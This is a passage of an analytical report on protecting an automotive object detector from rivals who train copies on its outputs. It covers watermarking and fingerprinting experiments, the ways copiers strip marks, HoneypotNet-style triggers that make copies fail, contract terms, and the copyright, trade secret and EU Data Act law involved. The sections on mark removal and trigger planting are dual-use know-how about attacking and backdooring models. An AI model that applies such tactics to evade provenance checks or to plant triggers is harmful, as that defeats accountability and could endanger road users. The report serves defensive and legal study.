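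| Method | 10 classes, probabilities | 10 classes, labels only | 100 classes, probabilities | 100 classes, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early method that doesn't rehearse copying | 1% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Entangled watermarks | 15% | 1% | 51% | 4% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 69% |

A low share of matches can still be strong evidence if models that aren't copies almost never give the secret answer. In the same experiments, unmarked classifiers never gave the secret answer to the entangled triggers. If a copy gives it for 15% of 500 triggers, the operator sees 75 matches instead of the expected number of about none. The 1% in the labels-only case is rounded up from 0.6%, so it would mean only about 3 matches, which is much weaker evidence.

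The T2S mark lowered the 10-class target's accuracy from 90.1% to 89.5%. It also survived when the harvester sent pictures from other collections, and when a second harvester copied the copy. A copy that used a vision transformer, a very different architecture, gave the secret answer for 81% of the triggers.

The results for entangled watermarks, HoneypotNet and T2S all come from classifiers. A detector's output is closer to a bare label, and entangled watermarks nearly vanished when the outputs were bare labels. T2S looks more promising, but someone would have to adapt it to boxes and missed objects before an operator could rely on it.

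### How harvesters can weaken a mark

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on better data. Koda and Morikawa let their simulated harvester fine-tune each copy on images with clean human labels, which made up a tenth of its total collection. They also tried deleting the smallest parameters, and a more elaborate method that uses the fine-tuned model as a teacher. None of these reliably removed the mark unless the copy also became much worse at detecting objects.

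The fine-tuning test was less demanding than it might seem, because the clean images in the traffic-sign experiment contained no objects from the chosen group. Retraining therefore had no examples from which to correct those boxes. A commercial harvester with thousands of human-labelled road images would probably have examples of most common objects.

Filtering works better. Koda and Morikawa simulated a harvester who finds 80% of the altered boxes and restores them. With a 3% group and boxes enlarged by 10%, this lowered the AUROC from 100% to 86% on the VOC scenes and from 99.9% to 59% on traffic signs, but it stayed at 100% on the COCO scenes. They consider this harvester unrealistically capable, because the detector's unaltered boxes also differ from human ones, which makes the altered ones hard to pick out.

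A harvester could instead keep the operator's classes and redraw every box with a free model that outlines objects. This would remove most marks that depend on the size or position of boxes, and the harvester wouldn't have to pick out the marked boxes or know anything about the mark. The method costs little, and where free models can outline an object but not name it, keeping the classes preserves the operator's main advantage. Koda and Morikawa did not test this method, but an operator should include it in any test of its own mark.

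Mixing in data from other sources dilutes a mark. If harvested labels make up a quarter of a rival's training data and the rest comes from human annotators, the copy may retain only a quarter of the offset, and the operator would then need 16 times as many boxes to detect it. Mei and colleagues found a similar effect with T2S when they trained a smaller classifier on a marked model's answers together with the true labels. It gave the secret answer for 74% of triggers with 10 classes and 81% with 100 classes, compared with 99.9% and 95% for copies trained on the answers alone. The smaller model also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the drop. Harvesters who mix sources are likely to make the best copies, so marks may be weakest in the copies that harm the operator most.

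### Recognising a copy by its mistakes

An operator can also look for a copy by checking for the original's systematic errors, some of which a copy inherits. This method, called fingerprinting, doesn't alter customers' outputs, and it works on copies made before the operator thought of marking its data.

The operator first collects mistakes that its own detector makes repeatedly, such as a certain kind of postbox that it reports as a pedestrian. It then counts how many of these mistakes the suspect shares. If the operator tests n mistakes, an independent detector shares each with probability p, and the suspect shares k, the result in standard errors is

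z = (k − n·p) / √( n·p·(1 − p) )

Suppose the operator's detector makes 500 different mistakes, independent detectors share 4% of them, and the suspect shares 60. The operator would expect an independent detector to share about 20, with a standard error of 4.4, so the suspect's count is 9 standard errors above that.

The weakness of this test is that the 4% may be too low. Two companies that train on the same public dataset learn the same labelling errors, and two that start from the same pre-trained network may confuse the same objects. If independent detectors with this shared background have 12% of the mistakes in common, the operator should expect an innocent rival to match 60 out of 500. The operator can estimate p by testing detectors released before its own product, since these can't be copies of it, but the estimate should include some that use the same public data and starting network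 as the suspect.

Koda and Morikawa's unmarked copies show that inherited quirks can be unpredictable. In the experiment on pedestrians and riders, the copies drew larger boxes on the chosen group than the original did, although nobody had altered the labels, and the test separated them from independent detectors with an AUROC of 87%. On the VOC scenes at 2%, unmarked copies scored lower than independent detectors in 92% of comparisons. Copying left a trace in both cases, but in opposite directions, so the operator would have had to know in advance whether copies would score higher or lower.

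To check whether a classifier is a copy, the operator can test it on images close to the border between two classes, where independently trained models often disagree. A similar test for detectors could use objects that the original barely detects, such as a cyclist reported with a confidence of 0.52 when the threshold is 0.50. A suspect model could match the original on one such object by chance, but hundreds of matches are hard to explain that way.

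### Avoiding a wrongful accusation

The published results are little help in estimating how often these tests would accuse an innocent company. An AUROC of 100% means that some value of S separated the copies from the independent detectors in that experiment, but the operator can't determine from it which value to use next time. Even if none of 30 independent detectors exceeds a limit set in advance, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 10%. Koda and Morikawa's independent detectors also shared an architecture and a set of training images. Real competitors' detectors differ much more in both, so their values of S probably vary more too.

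An operator that searches for a pattern after seeing the suspect's outputs can easily mistake chance for a mark. If it examines 1,000 features, such as the colour of a car or the side of the road, about 23 will by chance show an offset of more than two standard errors in the expected direction. The operator should therefore fix the key, the test images, the calculation and the limit before it examines the suspect, and deposit a dated copy of them with someone independent. The deposit also helps it rebut the objection that it invented the key to fit the result.

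To check the result, the operator can run the same test with 1,000 random keys it never used. If the suspect's result for the real key is no more extreme than many of its results for the random keys, the model has ordinary biases and not a copied mark. The operator should also test as many unrelated detectors as it can obtain, and have someone who doesn't know which one is the suspect do the calculation.

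A genuine mark shows where data came from but not who took it. A rival may have bought its labels from a supplier that harvested them without saying so. It may also have used videos that a customer published with the operator's boxes drawn on them, or outputs that a car maker had permission to share. The operator should rule out these explanations before accusing the rival. Giving each customer a separate mark helps with this, provided the operator can obtain the data itself, because such marks are much harder to find in a trained model.

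### The danger of planting triggers in driving software

A mark that survives copying changes how the copy behaves, and the copy may end up steering a car. A trigger that makes a classifier label a truck as a frog is harmless in a laboratory, but in traffic the same kind of trigger could make a car overlook a truck and endanger people who had no part in the copying. HoneypotNet's ability to make a copy fail is therefore a reason not to use it for driving systems. Anyone who discovered the secret pattern, such as a dismissed employee, could also print it on a poster and use it against every car that runs the copy.

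Altered boxes are less dangerous but can still cause harm. Software that judges distance by the height of a box would place a pedestrian 30 metres away at 37.5 metres if the box were 20% too small. Koda and Morikawa tested both shrunken and enlarged boxes. An enlarged box makes the pedestrian seem closer, which is the safer error, but a 20% enlargement also adds 18 centimetres to each side of a car 1.8 metres wide, and a following car might brake for an obstacle that isn't in its lane. The operator's paying customers receive the same altered boxes, so they face this risk before any harvester does.

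Choosing the group automatically makes this worse. For pedestrians and riders, the program picked out barely recognisable people in dark surroundings because the network represented them similarly. These are among the road users a detector is most likely to miss, and a safety engineer would not have chosen them. Someone should review the group before the operator marks anything, and exclude any people, animals, moving vehicles, traffic lights and signs.

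For the invented car, this leaves a fairly modest set of marks. The operator can hide a separate pattern for each car in the last digits of the object list on the encrypted Ethernet link. This would identify leaked data without moving any box by a meaningful amount, and the braking and steering functions would still get the unmarked list. The operator can also enlarge the boxes of one kind of roadside object, such as litter bins, by 5% in the outputs for development partners, and tell the partners' safety engineers that some boxes carry a mark of up to that size. Since few copies will retain much of a mark on litter bins, the operator should also keep a dated archive of its detector's mistakes on a fixed set of images, which costs almost nothing and puts nobody at risk.

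## Contract terms against training on outputs

An operator that finds its mark in a rival's detector still needs a legal ground for complaint, and the simplest is breach of contract. Tiwari, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in November 2026, calls contract the most direct tool available today against training on another company's outputs. But a contract helps only if the harvester agreed to a clause that covers what it did, and many common clauses don't.

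### How common wording misses harvesting

Software contracts usually ban reverse engineering. The AWS Customer Agreement, in a copy kept by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, forbids customers to "reverse engineer, disassemble, or decompile" the services or to "derive the source code" of their software in any other way. Someone who sends images to a vision service, stores the bounding boxes it returns and trains a detector on them never reconstructs source code, so they can plausibly argue that the ban doesn't apply.

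A ban on extracting the model is only slightly better, because a substitute is a new network with its own parameters. The AWS (2026) service terms, dated 11 May, forbid customers to "extract or derive" any model, parameters or weights. The operator could argue that a substitute is a model derived from the service, and the harvester could argue that the clause concerns theft of the original, so a judge would have to decide.

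Terms that depend on the user's purpose leave another gap. The same AWS terms forbid using an AI service to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model". A car-park company might send its camera images to the service to count vehicles, keep the answers, and train its own detector on them a year later. This may not break the rule, because the company generated the outputs to count vehicles.

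A clause that bans only competing products does not cover a customer who trains a substitute model to use with its own cameras and never sells it, although the operator loses that customer's fees. A clause can also cover too few people. Older terms for Google's translation service barred customers and "third parties under its direction" from using the service to train a similar one. An independent company that buys the outputs from a customer is not under that customer's direction, so this wording does not cover it.

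### What the clause should say

A clause that avoids these gaps might read:

> The customer will not use Outputs, or data derived from them, to train or fine-tune a machine-learning model, or to choose or correct training data for one, and will not let anyone else do so. "Outputs" means all classes, boxes, scores, positions, distances, speeds and tracks that the system produces, whether the customer obtains them from an interface, screen, data bus or log file. The customer may use Outputs to test the system, compare it with others, repair a vehicle or investigate a crash.

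"Data derived from them" covers labels that a harvester has rounded, merged or redrawn with a free model. "Choose or correct" covers using the outputs only to pick frames for human annotators. That use is hard to detect, and some customers will refuse to give it up.

IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, forbids customers from using "any Output to develop, train or improve any AI or ML models", or letting anyone else do so. The image-generator company Black Forest Labs, in terms that Microsoft publishes for its Azure cloud service, bans making "synthetic training data" for models that do substantially the same thing as its own.

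A limit on storage is easier to enforce than a limit on purpose, because an auditor who finds results stored past the limit doesn't have to work out why the customer kept them. Microsoft's Azure terms in force in September 2026 let customers keep most results from its map service for at most six months. A contract can also restrict what the service connects to. The same terms ban connecting the map service to a vehicle's dashboard, systems or sensors. A perception supplier that limited storage would have to allow longer periods for crash records and safety tests.

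The contract also needs to give the supplier a right to check that the customer is following the clause. The most useful records show where each of the customer's training images came from, who or what labelled it, and which models used it. A customer won't want a supplier's engineers reading these records, so the contract should name an independent auditor who reports only whether the customer broke the clause. The auditor can often check just a sample of the images. If 0.1% of a company's training images carry harvested labels, and the auditor can recognise them, checking 3,000 images at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

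The contract should specify the remedies for a breach. The operator will want to suspend access, have the harvested labels deleted and stop the sale of models trained on them. Deleting a model that already controls braking in cars on the road could endanger their drivers, so the clause should allow time to replace it. The ban on training must also outlast the contract, or a customer could keep the outputs and train on them once the contract expires.

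### Google's and Amazon's terms

The table compares Google Cloud's terms as they stood in late July 2026 with AWS's terms of 11 May 2026. The AWS terms name Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, among the services they cover. An earlier version of Google Cloud's terms, dated 22 December 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025), lists Cloud Vision in the section on AI services.

| Subject | Google Cloud | AWS |
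|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | Customers may not use output to "create or improve models similar to a Google Model" | Customers may not generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model" |
| Replacing the service with a copy | Expressly banned | Banned if the customer generated the outputs for that purpose |
| People the training ban names | The customer, who must also prevent end users from doing it | The customer |
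| Response to a suspected breach | Immediate suspension if the customer seems to be building a competing product | Usually two business days' notice to remove offending content, then suspension |
| Provider's use of customers' images for training | Only with the customer's permission | Allowed for Rekognition unless the customer opts out |

Google's wording fits harvesting better because it depends on what the customer does with the output, whatever the original purpose. The car-park company would break Google's terms but perhaps not Amazon's. Amazon's ban is wider in one respect because, on its plain reading, it covers training any AI model. On that reading, it would cover a robot maker that has the service label pictures in order to train a steering model, even though that model is not similar to an image-recognition service.

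A provider can restrict how customers use outputs even when the customers own them. AWS, for example, says that the output belongs to the customer but restricts training on it.

Google makes an exception for customers who use its own tools to fine-tune or distil a model. In December 2025 the exception mentioned only fine-tuning. Google owns the intellectual property in the resulting model, and only the customer may use it. A perception supplier could offer something similar, such as a smaller detector for a customer's older cars, and charge for a copy the customer might otherwise make in secret.

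Both providers let customers run benchmarks. Customers who publish the results must give enough detail for others to repeat the test, and must accept tests of their own products in return. Allowing benchmarks also suits perception suppliers, since a car maker needs to compare two detectors to choose sensibly between them.

Microsoft's rules differ from product to product. One set of rules for Microsoft's AI services, according to DailyAI, bans reverse engineering, automated data extraction, and using the services' data to "create, train, or improve" another AI service, each in a separate sentence. The separate rule on training suggests that a ban on reverse engineering is not enough to cover it. These rules and the Azure clauses above cover different products, so a customer of Azure's image-recognition service should check the terms for that service.

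Comparisons like this date quickly. Google Cloud lists changes to its service-specific terms on 11 days between January and July 2026, and ConductAtlas detected another change to Amazon's in October. An operator that revises its terms this often should keep every version and record which one each customer accepted. Otherwise it may be unable to prove that the training ban was in force when the harvester sent its images.

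### Licences for software that runs outside the operator's servers

Suppliers and car makers seldom publish their contracts with each other, but Google's standard terms from December 2025 include licences for software that runs in factories and cars. Customers of its Visual Inspection AI, which looks for defects in products, may download the software only for an agreed period and number of cameras. These limits also cap how many labels a customer can collect. For some of the software it licenses, Google may collect usage figures automatically, and customers must not interfere. It can also demand a written usage report within 30 days.

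The licence for Google's Automotive AI Agent, an assistant for cars, lets the car maker grant drivers whatever rights they need to use the software on their devices. When the contract ends, the car maker must delete its own copies, but the software stays permanently in cars that already have it.

A perception supplier faces the same situation, because the car in the invented example may go on producing labelled boxes for 15 years after its maker switches to another supplier. The supplier therefore needs the training ban in both its contract with the car maker and the car maker's licence to the owner, and both agreements have to last as long as the cars do.

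### The dispute between Mobileye and Tesla

The best-known public dispute over a perception contract was between Tesla and Mobileye, which supplied the camera system for Tesla's Autopilot. In July 2016 Mobileye announced that the companies would part. Tesla said at the time, according to Reuters, that Mobileye had been unable to keep pace with changes to Tesla's products. On 14 September Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, gave Reuters a different reason: Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety".

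Tesla replied the next day, in a statement printed in full in Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye's comments on Autopilot*. It said Mobileye had realised in late July that Tesla would use its own vision software in future cars, and had then set conditions for continuing to supply the existing hardware:

- Tesla would pay a higher price, applied retroactively.
- It would accept "extremely unfavorable terms of sale".
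- It would use data from its cars' cameras only to help Mobileye develop products.
- It would work with Mobileye on Tesla's vision software, and buy future vision processing from Mobileye until at least "level 4", the stage at which a car can drive itself without supervision under certain conditions.

Tesla said it refused to give up its own software, and that Mobileye then stopped supporting future hardware and presented this as a safety decision. Electrek adds that Mobileye kept shipping the existing chip.

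Mobileye denied that it ended the relationship because of Tesla's project. Willems reports its account in *Tesla, Former Supplier Continue Their Vicious Public Row*. Mobileye said it told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in early 2015 that the system was a driving aid and not safe for hands-off use. Musk reportedly agreed, but then released Autopilot with a hands-off mode. After a fatal crash in May 2016, Musk allegedly blamed Mobileye, which then ended the relationship. Mobileye said it knew little about Tesla's vision work except that Tesla "had put together a small team". Willems quotes no reply from Mobileye to the allegation about camera data.

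The evidence for the data demand is therefore one side's statement, made during a public dispute. Neither account contains a claim that Tesla trained anything on Mobileye's outputs, and the dispute is not evidence that it did. The alleged demand concerned images from Tesla's cameras, which Tesla could have labelled by hand.

If Tesla's account is right, though, the demand would have been a stronger protection than any ban on using outputs, because a car maker that can't use its own images can't train on anybody's labels for them. It would also have stopped Tesla from building an independent system with images from its own fleet. The timing Tesla describes would have favored such a demand, because a car maker can't quickly replace a chip in a car it is already producing. A car maker should settle its rights to images and outputs before it designs a supplier's camera into a car. Volkswagen's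 later complaint about how Mobileye's contract treated data from its cars suggests that Tesla was not the only customer concerned about these rights.

### People who never agreed

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Tiwari points out that a competitor who sends queries through an intermediary, or buys harvested outputs from a data broker, may not break any contract at all. With cars this gap is wider, because anyone in the passenger seat can see the screen:

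| Person who could collect outputs | Agreed to the operator's terms? | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Yes, in the supply contract | Require the same ban in its contracts with test partners and dealers |
| First owner | Probably, if the sale or the car's set-up included a licence | Keep the clause short and easy to find |
| Later owner | Often not | Ask for agreement when the new owner sets up an account |
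| Someone who rents the car | Usually only to the rental company's terms | Ask car makers to include the ban when they sell to rental companies |
| Passenger who films the screen | No | Show less detail |
| Company that buys recordings from a broker | No | Pursue whoever sold them, if that person had agreed |

An operator can require each buyer to pass the ban on to the next, but if one seller forgets, the next buyer isn't bound by it. A private owner who sells a car without mentioning the licence may have broken a promise, but can't afford to compensate the operator for a lost supply contract. The new owner, who never agreed to the ban, can record the traffic on the car's data bus every day.

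Asking people to accept the terms on the car's screen reaches more of them, but the car can't switch off emergency braking for an owner who declines. The operator could withhold an optional feature, such as a detailed view of surrounding traffic. That might achieve little, since the renters in Wang and colleagues' study of lane-keeping systems could read the car's data bus without using the display.

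The operator has the most control over customers who receive full object lists with matching images. These are mostly car makers and engineering firms that sign negotiated contracts, so a clause against training on outputs covers the most detailed outputs, though not the most public ones.

### Proving a breach and pricing it

To win a claim, the operator has to show that the defendant accepted the terms, obtained the outputs and trained on them. If the harvester used accounts in false names, as in the campaigns against Anthropic's language model, the operator first has to trace them to a company. The operator may be able to tell from its server logs that a customer sent 200,000 road images, but not what the customer did with the outputs. A watermark can help show that the defendant trained on them, as can training records obtained through an audit or a court order.

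The operator must then put a figure on its loss. A harvester who had Google's service label the 270,000 images in the earlier example would pay $605 and, after the cost of checking the labels, save about $73,000 compared with using human annotators. The operator may have lost far more. If a rival with a copied detector wins an order for 200,000 cars, and the operator would have made $30 on each, the loss is $6 million. But the rival will say it won on price, or that most of its training data came from elsewhere, so the operator has to show how much difference the copied labels made.

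A cap on damages can leave even a successful claim worth little. Google's terms for services it runs on other companies' clouds cap each party's liability at the past year's fees or $25,000, whichever is greater. If a perception supplier used a cap like this without an exception for harvesting, a customer who had paid $605 would owe at most $25,000 and still be $48,000 better off.

To avoid arguing about losses, the parties can agree on a fixed payment for each breach. If a harvester expects to save $73,000 and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the payment must exceed $730,000 to deter it. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a fixed sum, or reduce it, when it is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The operator therefore has a better chance of defending a sum based on its labelling costs, or on what it would charge for a licence to train on the outputs,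 than one chosen only to deter copying.

### Whether such terms are fair

The main argument for a training ban is that it protects the supplier's investment. A supplier may spend years collecting rare scenes and correcting labels. Without a ban, a customer could buy equipment for a few cars and copy much of that work by training on the outputs. Suppliers who can't prevent this may charge more, provide less output, or refuse to work with companies that might become rivals.

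Safety is a weaker argument for banning training. Mobileye said it had tried to gain more control over how Tesla developed Autopilot into a safe system. A supplier that may be blamed for a crash has good reason to restrict how a car uses its detections, for example by limiting hands-off driving. But this reason supports a training ban only to the extent that a system trained on those detections inherits mistakes that the supplier later fixes in its own product but can't fix in the copy.

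One objection to these terms is that they lock customers in. A customer barred from using a service to develop "a similar or competing product" has to start from nothing if it later wants its own system, and the supplier can raise prices in the meantime. Even a careful customer may be unable to prove that it built its system independently. If a car maker has stored a supplier's object lists beside its own video for years, its engineers may use them by accident, and the supplier can accuse it of doing so whenever it launches its own detector. Terms can also be one-sided, as when a provider trains on its customers' images by default but forbids customers to train on its outputs.

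The law limits some of these terms. Competition authorities may object if a supplier with few rivals uses its contracts to stop customers developing alternatives, and consumer law can void a clause that an ordinary car buyer would not expect. Google Cloud, for example, changed five sections of its general terms in November 2023 to comply with Australian law on unfair contracts. The AWS ban on reverse engineering applies only as far as the law allows.

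A ban on training with the supplier's outputs is easier to justify than a ban on building a rival system or on using the customer's own pictures. It protects the supplier's investment in producing the labels, but lets the customer have the same images labelled by people or a free model. For the hypothetical car, the supplier could apply the ban to each output for five years after the car produces it. By then, free models will probably label most of the objects in those outputs well, so the supplier gives up little, and the car maker knows when it can use its old logs without asking permission.

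## What the law allows without a contract

To stop harvesting by people who never agreed to its terms, an operator needs a legal right that binds everyone. Copyright, trade secret law and computer crime law each offer some protection, but they developed to deal with other kinds of copying, and harvesting often falls outside all three.

The table gives the likely outcome when a rival that has broken no contract sends pictures to an online service, records the data bus of a car it owns, or films a car's screen. Most of these outcomes are predictions, because no court appears to have ruled on copying a detector through its outputs.

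| Legal route | Querying a service | Recording the bus of one's own car | Filming the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Labels probably unprotected | Labels probably unprotected | Labels probably unprotected, but the artwork may be protected |
| EU database right | Weak claim | Weak claim | Weak claim |
| Trade secrets | Usually lawful, unless the rival uses deception or evades limits | Usually lawful | Lawful once the car is on sale |
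| Computer access law | Lawful with a valid account | Lawful | Doesn't apply |
| Ban on bypassing technical locks | Seldom relevant | May apply if the rival breaks encryption | Doesn't apply |
| Patents | Apply only if the substitute uses a patented method | Same | Same |

### Copyright in object labels

The leading American case on machine-made works is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his machine as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an author must be human, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Tiwari notes.

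A detector's object list has no human author in this sense, since nobody at the operator looks at the frame or draws the box. People can own copyright in works they make with the help of software. But the operator's engineers decided nothing about this particular frame, even if, as the operator could argue, they shaped every box when they chose the training data and defined the classes months earlier.

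Even a human annotator would have little copyright to claim. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy listings from another company's telephone directory, because no one creates facts, however hard they are to collect. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) relies on both cases to argue that training on a model's outputs doesn't infringe copyright. The position of a pedestrian in a picture is a fact, and most annotators would draw nearly the same box. An original selection of facts can be protected, so a dataset that experts selected by hand has a stronger claim to protection than the output of a camera that records whatever is in front of it.

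Copyright protects the operator's program code, but a substitute model contains none of it. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), a company bought licences for a competitor's statistics software, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that did the same things. The EU's highest court held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensed user may study the program to work out the ideas behind it. The operator's trained parameters may also be unprotected. Foley & Lardner's *IP Considerations in Protecting Autonomous Vehicle Software with Patents and Copyrights* argues that data, not a human, "authored" them.

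A car's screen is slightly different because a designer drew the icons and layout. A harvester who copied the icons into their own display could infringe copyright. One who films the screen only to read off positions has a good argument in the US that this is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Tiwari explains that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a court accepted a fair use argument for training a language model on legitimately obtained books, but not for keeping a library of pirated ones. A substitute trained on real road images wouldn't reproduce the icons at all.

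### The EU database right

EU law separately protects databases, even those without a human author. Under a 1996 directive, a company that invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from taking a substantial part of them, or from repeatedly and systematically taking small parts. The right lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it doesn't help an American operator.

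The investment has to go into collecting data, not creating it. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the board spent about £4 million a year on its database, but the EU's highest court disregarded the cost of drawing up lists of runners because the board was creating those lists. A detector arguably creates its boxes too, but the pedestrians it records are there whether or not it detects them, whereas a list of runners doesn't exist until someone draws it up. Germany's highest civil court accepted a similar argument in 2010 for records of lorries on toll motorways.

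A more basic obstacle is that the operator may have no database of outputs. If a service labels each uploaded picture and keeps nothing, the only collection is the one the harvester builds. A car that discards its object lists after a second has no collection either. The operator's archive of labelled drives probably qualifies as a database, but a harvester can copy a detector through its outputs without taking anything from that archive.

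For cars, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) weakens the claim further. It gives people access to data from connected products, and its Article 43 removes the database right from data that those products generate. Whether Article 43 covers object labels is debatable, because the act's access rules exclude them.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A detector's parameters and training data usually qualify. The law forbids acquiring them by improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception or breach of a duty of confidence.

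Trade secret law normally allows people to work out a secret from the product itself. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets people observe, study, disassemble and test a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, although a contract can restrict this.

These rules protect an owner who taps the bus of their own car and deciphers the messages, but not an engineer who received the message definitions in confidence during a development project and passed them to a new employer. Filming the car's screen is legally safer than tapping the bus, because the picture is visible to every buyer and therefore isn't secret.

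The law may give more protection to a car that hasn't gone on sale. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a chemical plant under construction and took pictures from which an expert could have worked out a secret process. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even if the flight was legal, because DuPont couldn't reasonably be expected to put a roof over an unfinished plant. A rival that used a long lens to film the screen of a prototype on a closed test track could face the same claim.

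### How far Compulife reaches

Operators of online services have a better argument from *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court accepted that a database as a whole could be a secret even though each entry was public. Compulife let anyone look up life-insurance quotes on its website. Competitors hired a hacker, who used a program to collect 43 million quotes, and then built a rival service. In 2020 the court, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reasoned that the public had implicit permission to look up as many quotes as a person could by hand, but that using a bot to take far more could be improper. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had acted improperly.

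Tiwari sees this as a possible but imperfect legal option for companies whose models have been copied. The argument has several weak points when applied to a detector.

One is the amount of data. A person who uploads one picture every 10 seconds for 8 hours a day can send the 10,000 images that MEAOD needed in under four days, but would need 94 days to send the 270,000 frames from the earlier example. An attack that needs fewer images therefore bears less resemblance to the mass collection in *Compulife*.

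The quotes came from the secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced a large part of it. A detector has no stored list of answers. The number of different colour images that fit into 1280 × 720 pixels has more than 6 million digits, so no harvester could collect a meaningful share of the answers. The operator would have to persuade a court that making a substitute with similar behaviour but different parameters amounts to taking the secret.

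The third difficulty is that a paying customer has express permission to send queries, whereas visitors to Compulife's website had only implied permission. A service that offers discounts for millions of images encourages large volumes. Tiwari considers it an open question whether collecting data within a provider's express permission can ever be improper. The 2024 court also noted that the competitors couldn't have done what they did without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, but a harvester who sends pictures to a detector copies no code.

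An operator can strengthen its legal position by stating a limit. A harvester who then opens several accounts under false names to get around the limit has exceeded its permission and used deception, which trade secret law lists as an improper means of acquiring a secret. This argument would apply much better to the accounts Anthropic described than to a single, heavily used account opened under a real name.

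The reasoning in *Compulife* is weakest for cars. The hypothetical car produces 864,000 boxes an hour whether or not anyone records them, and its owner sends no queries. A court might still call that amount infeasible, since nobody could write down that many boxes by hand. But the owner's explicit right to reverse engineer is a stronger argument than any the operator can draw from the case.

### Computer access and technical locks

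The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant looked up a number plate in an official database for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A customer with a valid account who wants to train a rival detector is in much the same position.

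Harvesting can become unauthorised once the operator withdraws access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures kept collecting data after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A federal appeals court held that its access was unauthorised once it received the letter. An operator that has identified a harvester should therefore send a written notice as well as block the account.

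Car owners can authorise access to the computers in their own cars, so recording data from the car's internal bus doesn't break this law. Neither does filming a screen, because that doesn't involve accessing a computer. But the law may well apply if an owner uses a key found in the car to log in to the operator's servers, because those computers belong to someone else.

Another US rule, section 1201 of the copyright statute, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. An unencrypted bus has no such lock. On an encrypted link, the object list alone probably isn't a copyrighted work, but a harvester may have to break into a control unit to get the key, and the unit's software is copyrighted. Courts disagree about whether bypassing a lock on copyrighted software is enough to violate section 1201. One appeals court required a connection between the bypassing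 and copyright infringement in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage-door remote controls. Another rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from this rule every three years. The vehicle exemptions cover diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, and a separate exemption covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian added an exemption that lets owners and lessees access, store and share a vehicle's operational data, including diagnostic data. An owner could argue that this includes object lists, but the wording doesn't mention them. The exemptions run until October 2027. They don't allow anyone to sell unlocking tools, so a harvester with 50 cars may have to build its own.

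Encryption therefore adds some legal protection to the technical kind, though mainly in the US and only against people who break the encryption.

### Patents on methods

A patent can protect the way a perception system works. According to Foley & Lardner, a company can patent a specific program that drives a car by applying a particular form of AI to laser and camera data, but not the idea of steering a car. The protection lasts 20 years and applies even against a rival that developed the same method independently.

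A patent helps only if the substitute uses the patented method. MEAOD's copies of Fast R-CNN used YOLOv5, a different architecture, so a patent on Fast R-CNN's design might not have covered them. The operator also has to publish its method to get a patent, so rivals can see what to avoid.

### What the EU Data Act lets users demand

The Data Act could help a harvester because it gives users of a connected product a right to the product's data. Users include owners, renters and lessees, and they can have the data sent to another company. The right covers raw data and data processed only enough to be understandable, such as a speed or a temperature. It excludes information "inferred or derived" from that data through further investment, particularly by complex proprietary algorithms.

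The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) applies this distinction to cars:

| Data | Can users demand them? |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images and laser scans | Yes |
| Radar signals before object detection or tracking | Yes |
| Raw CAN messages | Yes |
| The car's speed and location, and its fault codes | Yes |
| Whether a driver-assistance function is active | Yes |
| Object detection and classification | No |
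| Predicted paths, and commands for emergency braking or lane keeping | No |

Some CAN messages are hard to classify because they contain results from the detector, such as the distance to the car ahead. The Commission treats the nature of the information as decisive, which suggests that these messages are excluded even though they travel over the bus. An owner could cite the Commission's own list to argue the opposite. The act also gives sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as its main example of excluded processing, so an owner might argue that labels from a single camera aren't excluded. The Commission's list, however, excludes object detection regardless of how many sensors are used. But its guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these points.

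A rival could therefore use the act to get images, but not their labels. Images are available only if the car's designers made them retrievable, and the act doesn't cover data that the car processes and immediately deletes. A camera recording 1280 × 720 pixels at 30 frames a second produces about 300 gigabytes of uncompressed images an hour, which few cars would keep. Clips that a car sends to its maker's servers are easier to claim, because the Commission counts data on those servers as readily available.

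People who obtain data under the act may not use them to develop a competing connected product. According to Recital 32, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, competition law determines whether two products compete in the same market. A car maker couldn't use a rival's images to develop the camera system of a similar car, but a maker of warehouse robots probably could. The recital also says that reverse engineering can be a lawful use, for example to repair a product.

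This ban applies to data that someone accessed under the act. An owner who taps the car's wiring without asking anyone probably hasn't accessed the data under the act, so the ordinary trade secret rules would apply instead.

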